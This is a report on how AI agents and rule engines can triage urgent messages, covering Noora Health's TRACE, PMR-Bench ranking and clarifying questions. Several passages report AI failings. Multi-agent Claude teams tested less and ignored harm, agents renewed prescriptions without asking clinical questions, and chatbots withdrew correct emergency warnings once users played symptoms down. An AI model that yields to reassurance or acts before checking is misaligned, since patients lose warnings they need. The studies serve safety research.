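| The review queue is full | Let it wait its turn | Apply the two-way cut-off and alert a manager |
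| The sender doesn't answer a follow-up question | Close the ticket after a few days | Have a person call or approve the closure |

Zhou and Li's simulation sent a question to a person whenever either model returned an invalid label. Invalid labels made up at most 2.7% of a model's answers, so this precaution would add little work. If a message had no usable medical content, their prompt instead gave it a routine appointment and a flag for missing information. This is reasonable if someone acts on the flag. A patient who sends only "it's happening again" may be continuing a conversation that isn't in the model's input.

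A full review queue is dangerous because the agent's records will still show that it handled the message correctly. If the charger message waits three days for review, the customer is no better off than if the agent had filed it as routine. When reviewers can't look in time, the agent has to choose between the fast queue and routine filing, and it should send any message with more than a 2.4% chance of being urgent to the fast queue. Staff there will receive more false alarms, so a manager needs to know that the review queue has overflowed.

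*Agentic AI for Clinical Urgency Mapping and Queue Optimization* (2026), a simulation of busy outpatient clinics, recommends flagging any patient who has waited longer than a set time and having a senior nurse confirm every critical or high-urgency decision before the patient joins the queue. In one group of 248 patients, the agent rated 24.6% as less urgent than their labels, mostly by moving them from medium to low, and a nurse who saw only high-urgency decisions would miss those patients. The nurse's check could also delay real emergencies. A clinic could instead put patients rated critical or high-urgency in the fast queue at once and let the nurse move them down later. The waiting-time rule is more useful for catching patients whose urgency was underestimated, because it applies even when the agent was confident.

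Clinics need to take particular care with software that closes tickets automatically. If staff ask the sender of the refill message how the chest feels and hear nothing for three days, the ticket shouldn't be closed as if the patient had recovered, because a patient who has been taken to hospital wouldn't answer either.

### Who owns the message after the handover

A message can still get lost after a person has read it. For example, a reviewer might notice the tight chest, add a note and return the refill message to the shared inbox, where a pharmacist renews the tablets and closes the ticket. Both have done their usual jobs, but nobody has phoned the patient. To prevent this, the organisation can make whoever opens a handed-over message responsible for it until they record why it needs no action or another named person accepts it.

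Chains of AI agents can fail in a similar way. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions said to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. In some runs, one agent did the whole job. In others, a manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents running the same model.

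With the three more capable models, the teams' programs missed far more patients than the single agent's programs. Their sensitivity was 59 percentage points lower for Claude Mythos Preview, 36 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Claude Opus 4.6. For the two least capable models, the difference was about 5 points or less. In transcripts from Mythos Preview, agents in teams tested the finished program less often, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix the harm they noticed. Across all five models, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. Because the behaviours were not randomly assigned, this does not prove that they caused it.

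Srinivasan and colleagues had agents review each other's work, told every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety, and required programmers to report concerns to the manager, but none of these measures reliably closed the gap. Naming one programmer as safety lead worked better. The lead was responsible for the safety of the whole system and could change any file, including other agents' work. This raised the teams' sensitivity by an average of 26 percentage points, or 32 points when the manager also wrote a safety specification for everyone.

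The result was weaker in a second task, where the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. A safety lead alone made almost no difference, but the lead and the written specification together closed about two thirds of the gap.

These agents were all Claude models writing software, so applying the result to an inbox is an inference. The result is most relevant where one agent labels a message, another summarises it and a third drafts the reply, because each could do its part correctly while nobody responds to the danger. An organisation with such a chain could make one person responsible for urgent messages from arrival to reply, with the authority to reopen any ticket and change any step. That person could start by testing the whole system with the refill message to see whether anyone phones.

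## Letting the model read and fixed rules decide

People who take over a doubtful message often apply rules that nobody has written down. At Noora Health, the Indian non-profit that answers medical questions over WhatsApp, clinicians recognised emergencies by following a decision tree they had learned through training and experience. The language model that helped them had only a list of danger signs. The third option is to write down the decision tree, let ordinary software apply it, and use the language model only to read the messages.

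Noora Health switched to a system of this kind, called TRACE, in June 2026. Jagga and colleagues, who built it, argue that the old model was both interpreting messages and making clinical decisions, and that only the interpreting needs a language model. A model is good at recognising that "fits" means a seizure. Clinicians have already decided that a seizure is an emergency, and software can apply that decision the same way every time.

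### How TRACE sorts one message

Suppose a woman who is seven months pregnant asks when to book her next scan and adds "bachcha move nahi kar raha" (the baby is not moving).

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, translates the message into English to avoid the trouble with romanised spelling, which cost models up to 24 points in *Script Gap* (2025) on a score that combines sensitivity and precision.
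2. The model reads the translation alongside the clinicians' vocabulary of 745 phrasings for 184 symptoms. It lists every symptom it finds, here "reduced fetal movement", and any context the message gives, such as the stage of pregnancy.
3. A rule engine, which contains no language model, checks the symptoms against 231 rules. It also uses the woman's care programme and her stored due date. The rule for reduced movement applies from the second trimester, so TRACE flags the message.

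Of the 231 rules, 141 need only one symptom, such as a seizure. The other 90 also need a second symptom or a particular context. For example, burning urination in pregnancy counts as an emergency only with a fever.

This design suits buried signals. The model has to list every symptom, including the baby's movements, whereas a model that had to choose one topic might choose the question about the scan. It should also matter less if patients play down their symptoms. In the refill message, "probably just the cold weather" is not a symptom, so it doesn't affect the rules' output. The model could still decide that "a bit tight" is too mild to count as chest pain, but that is a narrower judgement than deciding how urgent the whole message is. Jagga and colleagues did not test buried or played-down symptoms separately, so these advantages are inferences from the design.

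### Most of the gain came from writing the rules down

The team compared the systems on 427 real queries, 147 of them emergencies. The counts in the table follow from the published rates.

| System | Emergencies caught | Sensitivity | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old prompt with a list of danger signs | 83 | 56.5% | 44 | 65.4% |
| Clinicians' rules placed in the prompt | 123 | 83.7% | 87 | 58.6% |
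| TRACE, with a separate rule engine | 119 | 81.0% | 73 | 62.0% |

Replacing the danger signs with the clinicians' rules raised sensitivity by 27 percentage points, even though the model still made the decision. Moving the rules into a separate engine then made no clear difference, since chance could explain the gap between 123 and 119. An organisation could therefore get most of the improvement by writing down what its experts do and adding it to the prompt.

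Both new versions also raised more false alarms than the old prompt, which is awkward because too many false alarms in daily use were one reason for the redesign. Under the earlier weights of 200 for a miss and 5 for a false alarm, the extra false alarms are still well worth accepting.

The rules and the correct labels both come from Noora Health's clinicians and protocol, so the test measures how closely each system follows that protocol. This is what the organisation wants from a routing agent, but the test does not measure whether patients do better. A planned randomised trial of the whole chatbot service is meant to measure that.

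*ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar pattern in a second triage system. A model chooses one of 314 telephone-nursing guidelines and answers the guideline's yes-or-no questions about a patient. The questions run from the most urgent level of care to the least, and the first "yes" determines the recommendation. The system recommended the right level of care in 95% of 566 written scenarios. Accuracy was 90% when a model read the chosen guideline and picked the level itself, and 47% when a model had no guideline.

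Those scenarios were unusually favourable, because the guidelines' publisher wrote each one to test a particular question. On two sets of cases from other sources, accuracy fell to 41% and 58%. Clinical experts judged that those cases had too little detail to decide without asking the patient for more information. ALLMTS treats anything the text does not mention as absent, which is reasonable for a nurse's full notes but risky for a patient's own message. Noora Health's rule on burning urination has the same weakness, because a woman may not think to mention that she has a fever.

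A separate rule engine may be more useful when a decision depends on many rules at once. In *Hybrid AI Patterns*, Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026) tested a model on invented intake interviews of different lengths. With the rules in its prompt, the model decided at least 58 of 60 interviews correctly when they had up to 48 questions, but only 39 of 60 at 64 questions and 31 of 60 at 96. The version with a rule engine the researchers had developed made no mistakes. Noora Health's model handled 231 rules in its prompt, perhaps because only a few of them apply to any short message.

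### Tracing a mistake to its cause

The main benefit of TRACE's separate engine is that staff can see which step went wrong. Jagga and colleagues published four mistakes TRACE made on the messages they used during development, including two misses.

In the first miss, a message reported that a pregnant woman's blood pressure had risen to 167. The model correctly identified both the severe hypertension and the pregnancy, but the rule for severe hypertension covered only women in the high-risk pregnancy programme, and she was in the general health programme. The remedy was for clinicians to extend the rule to all pregnancies. With the old system, someone would have had to read the model's reasoning, guess which prompt change might help, and rerun the full evaluation to check that nothing else had broken.

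In the second miss, a woman wrote that the date of her operation had passed and that she had completed nine months. She described no symptom, and the vocabulary had no entry for an overdue pregnancy, so the model had nothing to extract. TRACE can flag only dangers that someone has listed. Clinicians could add an entry and a rule, but only after someone had noticed the miss.

One of the two false alarms was a reading error, which is a problem for the engineers. A woman asked what to do if there was swelling on her unborn baby's lungs, and the model recorded that she herself had difficulty breathing. The other false alarm came from a rule that treated any prolonged bleeding after birth as an emergency. Clinicians could narrow that rule.

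To catch reading errors, Handschuh and colleagues recommend making the model quote the words behind each fact and having software confirm that the quote is in the message. This would catch an invented symptom, but probably not the mistake about the baby's lungs, because the words were in the message and the model misunderstood whom they concerned. The check can also reject correct readings when the model quotes badly. This happened with a small open model, and accuracy was 45%, compared with 60% for the model alone.

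Clinicians have added 48 rules since TRACE went live, without changing the prompt. Such changes can still cause regressions, although Jagga and colleagues say they can be made without causing any. A new rule leaves the model's reading unchanged, but it can raise new false alarms, and narrowing a rule can create new misses. A new vocabulary entry also changes the list the model reads. If the organisation keeps the symptoms extracted from past messages, it can check a revised rule against all of them without calling the model again.

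Tracing mistakes this way costs little. TRACE's model time costs about 0.093 cents per query, compared with 0.060 cents when the rules are in the prompt. At 50,000 queries a month, the difference comes to about $17, though Jagga and colleagues call it an obstacle to growth.

### TRACE in daily use

Since June, TRACE has sorted 152,421 queries and flagged 28,535 of them (18.7%) as emergencies. Nurses marked 17.8% of the flagged queries as false alarms, which implies a precision of about 82%, well above the 62% in the test.

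This may be partly because the test messages were harder than ordinary ones. TRACE wrongly flagged 26% of the non-emergencies in the test, and at that rate it would have flagged more than 18.7% of live queries even if none had been an emergency. Busy nurses may also have let some false alarms stand, and Jagga and colleagues consider the nurses' labels less reliable than the clinicians'. The nurses did not report more missed emergencies than before, but they can report only the misses they notice.

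### Keyword lists and danger signs

Plain keyword lists also apply fixed rules, but to words instead of meanings. Crisis Text Line, an American text-message counselling service, started in 2013 with a list of 50 words, including "die", "cut" and "suicide". Anyone who used one of them in their first few messages went to the top of the queue. According to Crisis Text Line's *Embracing AI to Save Lives*, the list missed messages such as "I am walking towards the bridge" and flagged ones such as "I'm not suicidal, just depressed".

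The service replaced the list with a statistical model trained on conversations that its counsellors had rated as high-risk. On more than 45,000 new conversations, false alarms fell by 52% and the miss rate by 13%. Intuition was also a poor guide to which words matter. *To: Anyone. Help Me* (Wollner, 2017) quotes the service's chief executive as saying that "ibuprofen", "Advil" or "aspirin" was 16 times as likely as "suicide" to lead to an emergency call.

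*Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* (Carpenter, Samori and colleagues, 2026) compared six published word lists with four language models on 4,062 tweets, 114 of them about opioids. The lists found 5% to 39% of the relevant tweets, and the models found 69% to 97%. The comparison probably makes the models look somewhat better than they are, because the researchers hand-labelled every tweet that GPT-4 had marked as relevant but only a small sample of those it had rejected. Four of the lists had higher precision than any model, so a short list of unmistakable words can still help catch obvious cases quickly.

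The same researchers imitated new slang by replacing drug terms with the names of Pokémon characters. The models still found 59% of the opioid tweets on average, while one official list found 10%. TRACE should have a similar advantage over a keyword list, because its model can connect an unfamiliar phrase with a listed symptom.

Using a model to interpret a list of danger signs falls somewhere between keywords and TRACE. Zhao and Samey, in *Enhancing Maternal Healthcare*, describe a model for MomConnect, a South African government service for mothers. The model matches each message to a short list of signs, such as "Baby moves less", or to "NOT URGENT". It also estimates the probability that any part of the message matches a sign, which suits dangers mentioned in passing. But the list doesn't account for context, so "Baby moves less" means the same thing at every stage of pregnancy. Zhao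 and Samey found that several of the model's mistakes involved messages that were ambiguous about urgency. Its artificial training data contained few ambiguous messages because another model had removed any that did not clearly match a sign.

### Messages that match no rule

If a patient writes "I just feel off", TRACE will probably find no symptom from its vocabulary, apply no rule and label the message a non-emergency, the same label it would give a question about vaccination dates. At Noora Health a nurse still answers the patient and can ask for details. If routine messages got an automatic reply instead, perhaps no one would ask.

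ALLMTS handles this slightly better. If the answer to every question is "no", it reports no match and recommends nothing, which happened in 9 of the 566 scenarios. A designer could send such messages to a person if the system separates "unwell, but no rule applies" from "no health complaint at all". Otherwise reviewers would receive every question about opening hours. Clinicians could also add "feels unwell, cannot say why" to the vocabulary and write rules for it, perhaps with a same-day call for anyone who is pregnant or has just had surgery.

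Another remedy is to have the model judge each request alongside the rules and to act on the more cautious result. The model could then flag an overdue pregnancy that no rule covered, but it could not overrule a rule that had found an emergency. Handschuh and colleagues describe a hackathon project that screened 500 invented invoices, 300 of which should have been rejected. The model alone paid 178 of the 300 and the fixed checks alone paid 89, but the combination paid none. It held back 7 of the 200 legitimate invoices, compared with 2 for the model alone. In an earlier test, before the team added further checks, the combination paid 29 of a separate set of 600 bad invoices. Combining the model and the rules also combines their false alarms, so a clinic would have to measure these before relying on this approach.

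### Writing rules for shops and moderators

This approach suits medicine because clinicians already agree on many danger signs. A shop would have to write most of its own list, but the list might be short: scorching, smoke, a burning smell, a swollen battery, a child who has swallowed a part. The model would extract "scorched casing" from the charger message, and a rule would send the message to the safety team whether or not the customer got a refund.

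Rules can also count similar hazards across complaints. If the system stores each extracted hazard with the product's batch number, a rule can alert a manager when a third complaint about a scorched charger from one batch arrives, even if a different employee handled each one. Language models are less reliable at this. In a test by Handschuh and colleagues on a portfolio of 100 agreements, a model working alone with little reasoning got none of six complete lists right. When the model only extracted the facts and rules compiled the lists, the system answered all ten questions correctly.

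Earlier attempts to find product hazards relied on keywords and had trouble with false alarms. *Identifying leading indicators of product recalls from online reviews* (2017) describes a keyword method for ranking toy reviews, and only 16 of the 100 reviews it ranked highest mentioned an injury. A model that reads for meaning should do better, but a shop would need to test that on its own refund requests.

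Fixed rules are harder to apply in moderation. The joke report mentions a knife, a meetup and a day, which a rule can use while ignoring the reporter's assurance that the other player is kidding. But "It would be a shame if he had trouble getting home on Saturday" contains almost nothing a rule can use except the day. People who intend harm may also learn the rules and word their messages to avoid triggering them, which patients have no reason to do.

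OpenAI's old rules for calling the police, like Noora Health's blood pressure rule, were too narrow to cover some dangerous cases. The company has since loosened them, and O'Leary promised periodic reviews of the thresholds its automated systems use. Noora Health could fix its rule by extending it to more patients, but OpenAI had to rely more on expert judgement. For moderators, fixed rules may work best as a minimum. A message that matches a rule would always go to a person quickly, and a person or a model would still need to judge messages that match none.

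## Ranking the whole queue instead of dividing it

Cut-offs, handovers and fixed rules all require someone to decide where "urgent" begins. The fourth option avoids that decision by having the agent rank all the waiting messages, with the neediest sender first. Staff then start reading at the top.

### The case for putting messages in order

Gatto and colleagues, who work mainly at Dartmouth College and its health system, give three reasons to rank messages instead of sorting them into classes. First, people disagree over what counts as urgent, so an agent trained on one clinic's labels may not suit another. Deciding which of two patients should get attention first is simpler. Second, labels give no order within a class. If an agent marks 12 messages urgent, a possible stroke could be the twelfth that anyone opens. Third, clinicians eventually read every message, typically within two or three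 working days, so the agent only has to decide who goes first.

Ranking also avoids the calibration problem, because only the order of the requests matters. Yamin and colleagues found that language models ranked emergencies well even when their stated probabilities were poor. An agent that is only slightly suspicious of the refill message would place it above the ordinary refill requests, and nobody would have to choose a cut-off low enough to catch it.

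It is less clear that clinicians agree more when they compare messages than when they label them. Two of the Dartmouth team's annotators chose the same patient in 17 of 20 pairs (85%), while Noora Health's two clinicians agreed on 83% of their emergency labels. The rates are similar, but the messages were different and 20 pairs is a very small sample.

### The Bradley-Terry model

To turn comparisons into a ranking, researchers often use a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each message has a score, s, and the chance that message A outranks message B depends only on the difference between their scores:

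P(A above B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Equal scores give 50%. Suppose three messages are waiting at a clinic: the refill message with a score of 2.5, a message about a month-old cough with 1.4, and a question about a vaccination certificate with 0.

| Pair | Difference in scores | Chance that the first ranks higher |
|---|---|---|
| Refill message and cough | 1.1 | 75% |
| Cough and certificate | 1.4 | 80% |
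| Refill message and certificate | 2.5 | 92% |

These are odds of about 3 to 1, 4 to 1 and 12 to 1. The third is the product of the first two, so the model can predict the odds for a pair that nobody has compared.

Training uses pairs of messages in which someone has chosen the more urgent one, and adjusts the scores to make those choices as likely as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the person's choice. If a nurse puts the refill message above the cough, the penalty is 0.29. If she puts the cough first, it is 1.39, and the scores change more.

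The scores have no natural zero. Adding 10 to all three would leave every percentage in the table the same. The refill message would rank first in this inbox whether the patient was having a heart attack or had a minor problem that was more urgent than the other two.

### How PMR-Bench works

Gatto and colleagues built PMR-Bench, a set of 1,569 messages, to test how well models make these comparisons. It contains 1,121 posts from a Reddit forum where verified clinicians answer medical questions, 388 real messages from patients of an American hospital, and 60 messages that experts wrote for the test. The hospital messages and the expert-written ones come with medical records.

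The team's scale has six levels, from 1 (emergency care now) to 6 (no medical attention needed). For the Reddit and hospital messages, a language model inferred the level from the clinician's reply. A message was a 1 if the clinician sent the patient to the emergency department and a 5 if the clinician suggested a home remedy. For the invented messages, nurses and doctors compared the two messages in each pair directly. A pair is easy if its messages are at least four levels apart, medium if they are two or three apart, and hard if they are closer.

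Using replies is inexpensive and captures what clinicians did. But when a clinician overlooked a danger, the message gets a low level, and a model that overlooks the same danger is scored as correct. The benchmark also excludes messages with unclear replies, and includes a Reddit or hospital pair only if a language model twice judged the order to be clear. Its messages were selected for acute symptoms, so a refill request that mentions a tight chest in passing might not have qualified. The benchmark therefore probably has fewer buried signals than a real inbox and is easier to sort.

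The instructions to the models also include a warning that patients sometimes sound more alarmed than their condition justifies, but no warning that they sometimes sound less alarmed than they should.

### What training improved

The researchers trained models in two ways. UrgentSFT trains a model on the correct answers to whether the second of two messages is more urgent. UrgentReward uses the Bradley-Terry penalty to train a model to score how well one message answers a request to write something more urgent than the other. Both methods run each pair in both orders and compare the results, which reduces any preference for the message that comes first.

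The table shows how often models chose correctly on the 566 pairs of real hospital messages. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 88% | 72% | 60% | 68% |
| Qwen3-8B with UrgentSFT | 92% | 80% | 64% | 74% |
| 8B reward model, untrained | 86% | 72% | 57% | 67% |
| 8B reward model with UrgentReward | 92% | 81% | 63% | 74% |
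| MedGemma 27B, untrained | 80% | 74% | 60% | 68% |
| MedGemma 27B with UrgentSFT | 92% | 78% | 72% | 77% |

"Untrained" here means without training on this task. On the Reddit posts, training raised MedGemma, a medical model from Google, from 76% to 88%.

The easy pairs matter most for safety. There were only 51, and the model ranked 92% of them correctly, which leaves four mistakes. In each, it ranked a patient who needed emergency or same-day care below one who did not need an appointment.

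One wrong comparison rarely changes a message's position much, because the final order depends on all its comparisons. This protects against random errors but not against a consistent misreading. If a model overlooks the tight chest in the refill message, it will do so in every comparison, and the message will lose nearly all of them.

The team scored each ranked inbox higher for urgent messages near the top and lower for urgent messages near the bottom. On an inbox of 31 hospital messages, UrgentSFT raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.52 to 0.77. The researchers also had some models assign each message one of the six levels, then sorted the messages by level. Pairwise comparison beat this method in six of nine tests without training and in four of five with it. Each data source supplied only one inbox of about 30 messages, so the results only tentatively favour comparison, especially for an organisation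 that plans to use a model without extra training.

Comparing emergency patients seems to have been easier. Healthcare Dive reported in 2024 that a general-purpose language model picked the sicker of two patients 89% of the time. The patient histories came from emergency department records, which clinicians write, and the patients in each pair may also have differed more in severity.

PMR-Bench tested only open models, and today's strongest models might do better. Reasoning before answering appeared to hurt performance, with Qwen3-32B falling from 70% to 53% on the hospital pairs. Part of that drop probably comes from the scoring. A model that reasons gives a plain yes or no, and if it gives the same answer in both orders, the tie counts as a mistake.

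Medical records helped little. On the invented messages, adding the record raised the trained MedGemma's score from 70% to 73% but lowered GPT-OSS 120B's from 62% to 59%. A ranking agent may therefore still miss dangers that are evident only from the patient's history.

Comparing every pair also takes many more calls to the model as the queue grows. Thirty messages make 435 pairs, or 870 calls at two calls per pair, and each new arrival adds 60 calls if the system keeps the earlier results. A support desk with 10,000 open tickets would need about 100 million calls. A sorting algorithm would need far fewer, but one wrong comparison could move a message a long way in the queue. Giving each message a single score takes even fewer calls.

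### Kaiser Permanente's faster inbox

Kaiser Permanente's medical group in Southern California has used a simpler kind of ranking since March 2023. Its Smart Messaging Tool labels messages by topic and moves those it classifies as high-acuity (likely to need prompt care) to the top of the inbox. TechTarget's *NLP patient portal add-on helps docs read messages faster* describes a study of more than 3 million messages from the tool's first two years. The tool categorised 81% of messages correctly, compared with 44% under the old system, which relied on patients to say how urgent their messages were. Response time for high-acuity messages fell from 22 hours to 5.

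The word "respond" may overstate the result, because the 17-hour reduction was in the time before a clinician first reviewed the message, according to The Permanente Federation's *Modern Healthcare Names Southern California Permanente Medical Group’s Khang Nguyen, MD* (2026). The patient could have waited longer for an answer.

The study compared the new tool with the old system, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have contributed. The medical group also introduced a Centralized Messaging Hub, staffed by clinicians who can handle many kinds of message, and extra readers would shorten waits whatever order the messages were in. The tool probably helped too, since moving a message to the top should get it read sooner, but the comparison can't separate the tool's share of the 17 hours from the hub's. If the tool's own labels determined which messages counted as high-acuity,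 the 5-hour figure also leaves out the emergencies it missed.

The Permanente Federation's *How an AI-powered messaging tool puts patient safety to the top* quotes Nguyen, a physician who led the tool's development, on a patient who writes that they can't move an arm. Such a patient may not know how little time they have to reach a hospital. The tool moves the message to the top of the queue, but five hours is still too long for someone having a stroke.

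A clinic for hormone disorders has reported a similar improvement on a smaller scale. DIHI, Duke University's institute for health innovation, says average turnaround fell from about three days to one after the clinic began sorting messages by predicted category. In February 2026 the team was still working on a formal evaluation.

### How a misjudged message sinks

The case for ranking is strongest where staff clear the whole inbox every day. A bad ranking can then delay a message by hours at most, whereas a message in an unread routine pile could wait indefinitely.

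Many inboxes don't work like that. In the health system studied in *Patient-Physician Messaging by Race, Ethnicity, Insurance Type, and Preferred Language*, 1% of the care team's response times were longer than 17,065 minutes, or almost 12 days. Staff may also close messages in the shared pool that epocrates describes, before they reach the clinician. An agent that ranked only the clinician's inbox would never see those messages.

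Suppose a clinic starts each day with 30 messages, reads 25, and receives another 25 overnight. If staff read in order of arrival, everyone gets an answer within two days. If they read by rank, the same five messages can stay at the bottom as long as the new ones outrank them. A refill message that the agent misjudges and ranks 28th every morning would wait until an unusually quiet day.

Staff also can't tell from a ranking alone whether a message is urgent enough to interrupt their work, because the top five messages may all be emergencies one day and the top one may be about a stuffy nose the next. If the refill message reaches the top at midnight, it will still be unread at eight the next morning unless something alerts a doctor, and an alert needs a fixed cut-off for urgency.

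If nobody reads the bottom of the queue, the ranking becomes a cut-off that moves with the workload. Suppose a gaming platform's moderators can read 2,000 reports a day and the software closes the rest. On a day with 10,000 reports, they read the top 20%. On a day when a popular game launches and 40,000 arrive, they read the top 5%. If the joke report about the knife ranks just inside the top 10% on both days, a moderator sees it on the first but not on the second, although the threat is the same. A shop that sends automatic replies to its lowest-ranked messages has the same problem.

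### Setting a maximum wait

The usual remedy is a limit on how long any message can wait. Gatto and colleagues suggest factoring time in the inbox into the ranking and mention that some health systems require a reply within 72 hours regardless of urgency.

The clinic that reads 25 messages a day might move any message left unread for two days to the top. A refill message that arrives on Monday morning and ranks 28th is still unread on Tuesday night. On Wednesday morning it moves to first place, and someone reads about the tight chest. At most five messages would become overdue at a time, so the clinic could still read at least 20 others that day in ranked order.

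A gentler version adds points for waiting. If scores run from 0 to 100 and each hour adds one point, a message that starts at 10 overtakes a new message with a score of 45 after 35 hours. The bonus has to be large enough to change the order of the queue. *Agentic AI for Clinical Urgency Mapping and Queue Optimization*, the simulation of a crowded outpatient clinic, uses a priority formula in which waiting adds no more than 0.06, while a step from high to critical urgency adds about 0.11. This capped bonus was supposed to stop low-priority patients from waiting indefinitely, but they waited 142 minutes on average, compared with 34 when the clinic saw people in order of arrival, and one patient in 20 waited about five hours or more in a six-hour session. The system also moved many patients up the queue, which lengthened the wait for the others.

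No rule of this kind can make up for a shortage of readers. If the clinic received 25 new messages a day but could read only 20, the backlog would grow until all 20 messages read each day were overdue ones. Staff would then be reading in order of arrival again, and a new emergency would wait behind the overdue messages.

The time limit also has to be short enough for the danger. The English practice that took three days to answer Allan Hamilton's email about his breathing would roughly have met a 72-hour limit. A four-hour limit would protect patients like him much better, but a clinic can meet it only with enough staff to read every message within four hours, and with that many staff, the order in which they read the messages matters much less.

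## Asking the sender before sorting

The first four options sort a message using what the sender has written and any records on file. If the fact that decides the urgency is missing from both, a better model or a lower cut-off only improves the guess. In the fifth option, the agent asks the sender for that fact.

### What one answer can change

The tight chest in the refill message could mean a strained muscle, a cold or a heart attack. The agent can't tell which by rereading the message, but it might find out by asking, "Does the tightness spread to your arm or jaw, or come with sweating or breathlessness?" A patient who says yes needs an ambulance, but one who replies that it only hurts when they press on their chest, after a day of moving furniture, can probably wait for a nurse to call.

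*CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) gives a similar example, in which someone writes only that they feel dizzy and asks what to do. If they add that one side of their body is weak, it is an emergency, but if they add that they skipped a meal and soon felt better, brief self-care advice may be enough.

The losses given in earlier sections allow a rough estimate of the value of asking a question. Suppose 1,000 messages each have a 6% probability of being urgent, so 60 of them are. Escalating all 1,000 would lead to losses of 4,700 from false alarms. Suppose instead that the agent asks one question first, and 80% of the urgent senders answer yes but only 10% of the others do.

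| Answer | Urgent | Not urgent | Probability of urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 48 | 94 | 34% |
| No | 12 | 846 | 1.4% |

With a cut-off of 2.4%, the agent escalates everyone who answered yes and nobody who answered no. The 94 false alarms and 12 misses cost 2,870, about 40% less than before. This assumes everyone replies immediately, which is optimistic for email.

A question can help even when the agent has detected nothing wrong, as with the customer who wrote "please cancel my next delivery, those pills and I don't get along". The company could ask everyone who cancels a medicine whether it caused any problems, so the question wouldn't depend on the agent detecting a warning sign. Some customers would click "no" without thinking, and someone would have to sort the other replies.

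One or two questions are enough only if they are the right ones. Zhu and colleagues had 11 models interview their simulated emergency patients. After two questions, the patients had revealed about 19% of the facts they could report. After six they had revealed about 53%, and after ten between 58% and 68%. The researchers also measured the uncertainty in a separate statistical model's estimate of each patient's urgency, on a scale where 1.6 means all five levels are equally likely. Uncertainty fell by 0.2 to 0.3 between the second question and the sixth, but by only 0.05 to 0.10 between the sixth and the tenth. A routing agent only has to choose a queue, so it may need fewer facts, but if it asks just one question, the answer must be able to change that choice.

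### How often models ask before acting

Hua and colleagues rebuilt 500 cases from medical dialogues and consultations, and revealed each patient's information in one to three stages. At each stage, one of four responses was right: asking for more information, advising self-care, recommending non-urgent care or recommending urgent care. They tested 11 models on 269 stages, and at 74 of these the model should have asked. The models did so in 19.0% of their answers when they saw only the patient's words, and in 33.5% when they were also given a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. The most common mistake was recommending non-urgent care too early, in 42% of the answers with the instruction.

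Some of the other two thirds of those answers did include a question. GPT-5.5 assigned each answer to a single action, so an answer that gave advice first and asked something at the end could count as advice. The instruction to be action-oriented may also have discouraged asking. But a question at the end is easy to miss. In the dizziness example, ChatGPT gave self-care tips and a long list of emergency signs before it asked anything.

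The models did better once they had all the patient's information. With the instruction, they chose the right action in 73.9% of final stages, compared with 58.4% of all stages. Some of that gain must come from the final stages including fewer situations where the model should have asked.

Models seem to ask more readily when asking is one of the available actions. In *PSEBench* (2026), models sorted reports of patient safety incidents and could request a missing fact. On 1,362 reports that lacked one, the Claude, Gemini Pro and GPT-5.5 models averaged roughly one question per report. Three medical models almost never asked. A small Llama model asked four or more questions about most reports, but seldom about the missing fact. A designer could therefore add "ask the sender" to the agent's list of labels, next to the queue names.

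Without such an option, models may not detect that they have too little information. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) points out that a patient may not have mentioned a symptom because nobody asked about it. When a stress test it cites cut patients' histories to 20% of the full information, the share of cases in which models identified the information as insufficient for a decision rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%.

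An agent that can carry out requests has even more opportunity to act too soon. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon, simulated 1,200 patients contacting a primary care service and gave ten models tools for booking appointments, renewing prescriptions and similar tasks. Two language models graded the conversations. On triage quality, which includes asking suitable questions before acting, pass rates ranged from 32% to 88%. All the models reliably escalated obvious emergencies. They did worse on administrative requests, a category that would include the refill message, and often renewed a prescription or changed a pharmacy without asking any clinical question, even for patients on complicated combinations of drugs.

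The same model could also ask careful questions in one conversation and act too early in the next. The four strongest models averaged between 3.45 and 3.77 out of 5 for triage, with standard deviations of roughly 0.8 to 0.9. Some of this variation came from the patients' personalities. Models did worst with sceptical, stoic and terse patients, who volunteer little, and GPT-5.5's average score differed by 0.79 points between the personality types it handled best and worst. Stoic patients in this simulation play down their symptoms, so the patients most likely to bury a sign of danger were among those the models assessed least well.

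General ability did not guarantee good triage either. Gemini 3.1 Pro carried out tasks correctly in 95% of conversations but passed on triage in only 36%. A clinic could make the questions a fixed step the agent must complete before it renews anything. Vatanparvar and colleagues tried something similar by writing clinical screening into the agent's instructions, and pass rates rose to nearly 99% on every measure. But they wrote those instructions after studying failures on the same benchmark, so the improvement may be smaller with other patients.

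### Chatbots that withdrew a correct warning

An agent that asks the sender a question can revise its assessment, unlike one that sorts a message once, but the sender may use the reply to play down the danger. Reassurance from relatives in a single message had mixed effects in the studies described earlier, but reassurance from the patient during a conversation seems to be more dangerous.

*SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) tested three health chatbots that organisations had built for real users on WhatsApp: one for hearing problems in South Africa, one for diabetes and lifestyle coaching in Kenya, and one that screens people in India for a breathing rehabilitation programme. A language model played the users, with personalities and situations that local experts had checked against real conversations. These simulated users revealed their symptoms gradually over up to ten exchanges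 and often resisted advice to seek care. Each chatbot ran on two models, and the tests covered more than 5,000 conversation turns.

The chatbots often recognised an emergency and then withdrew the warning. One simulated user in Kenya was 32 weeks pregnant and had noticed her baby moving less. The chatbot told her to get urgent care. When she replied that she had felt a couple of small movements earlier and that babies sleep a lot, the chatbot agreed that this could be normal. Another user reported bleeding at 18 weeks, but suggested that sex had caused it and said it had stopped. The chatbot told her it was usually not a problem.

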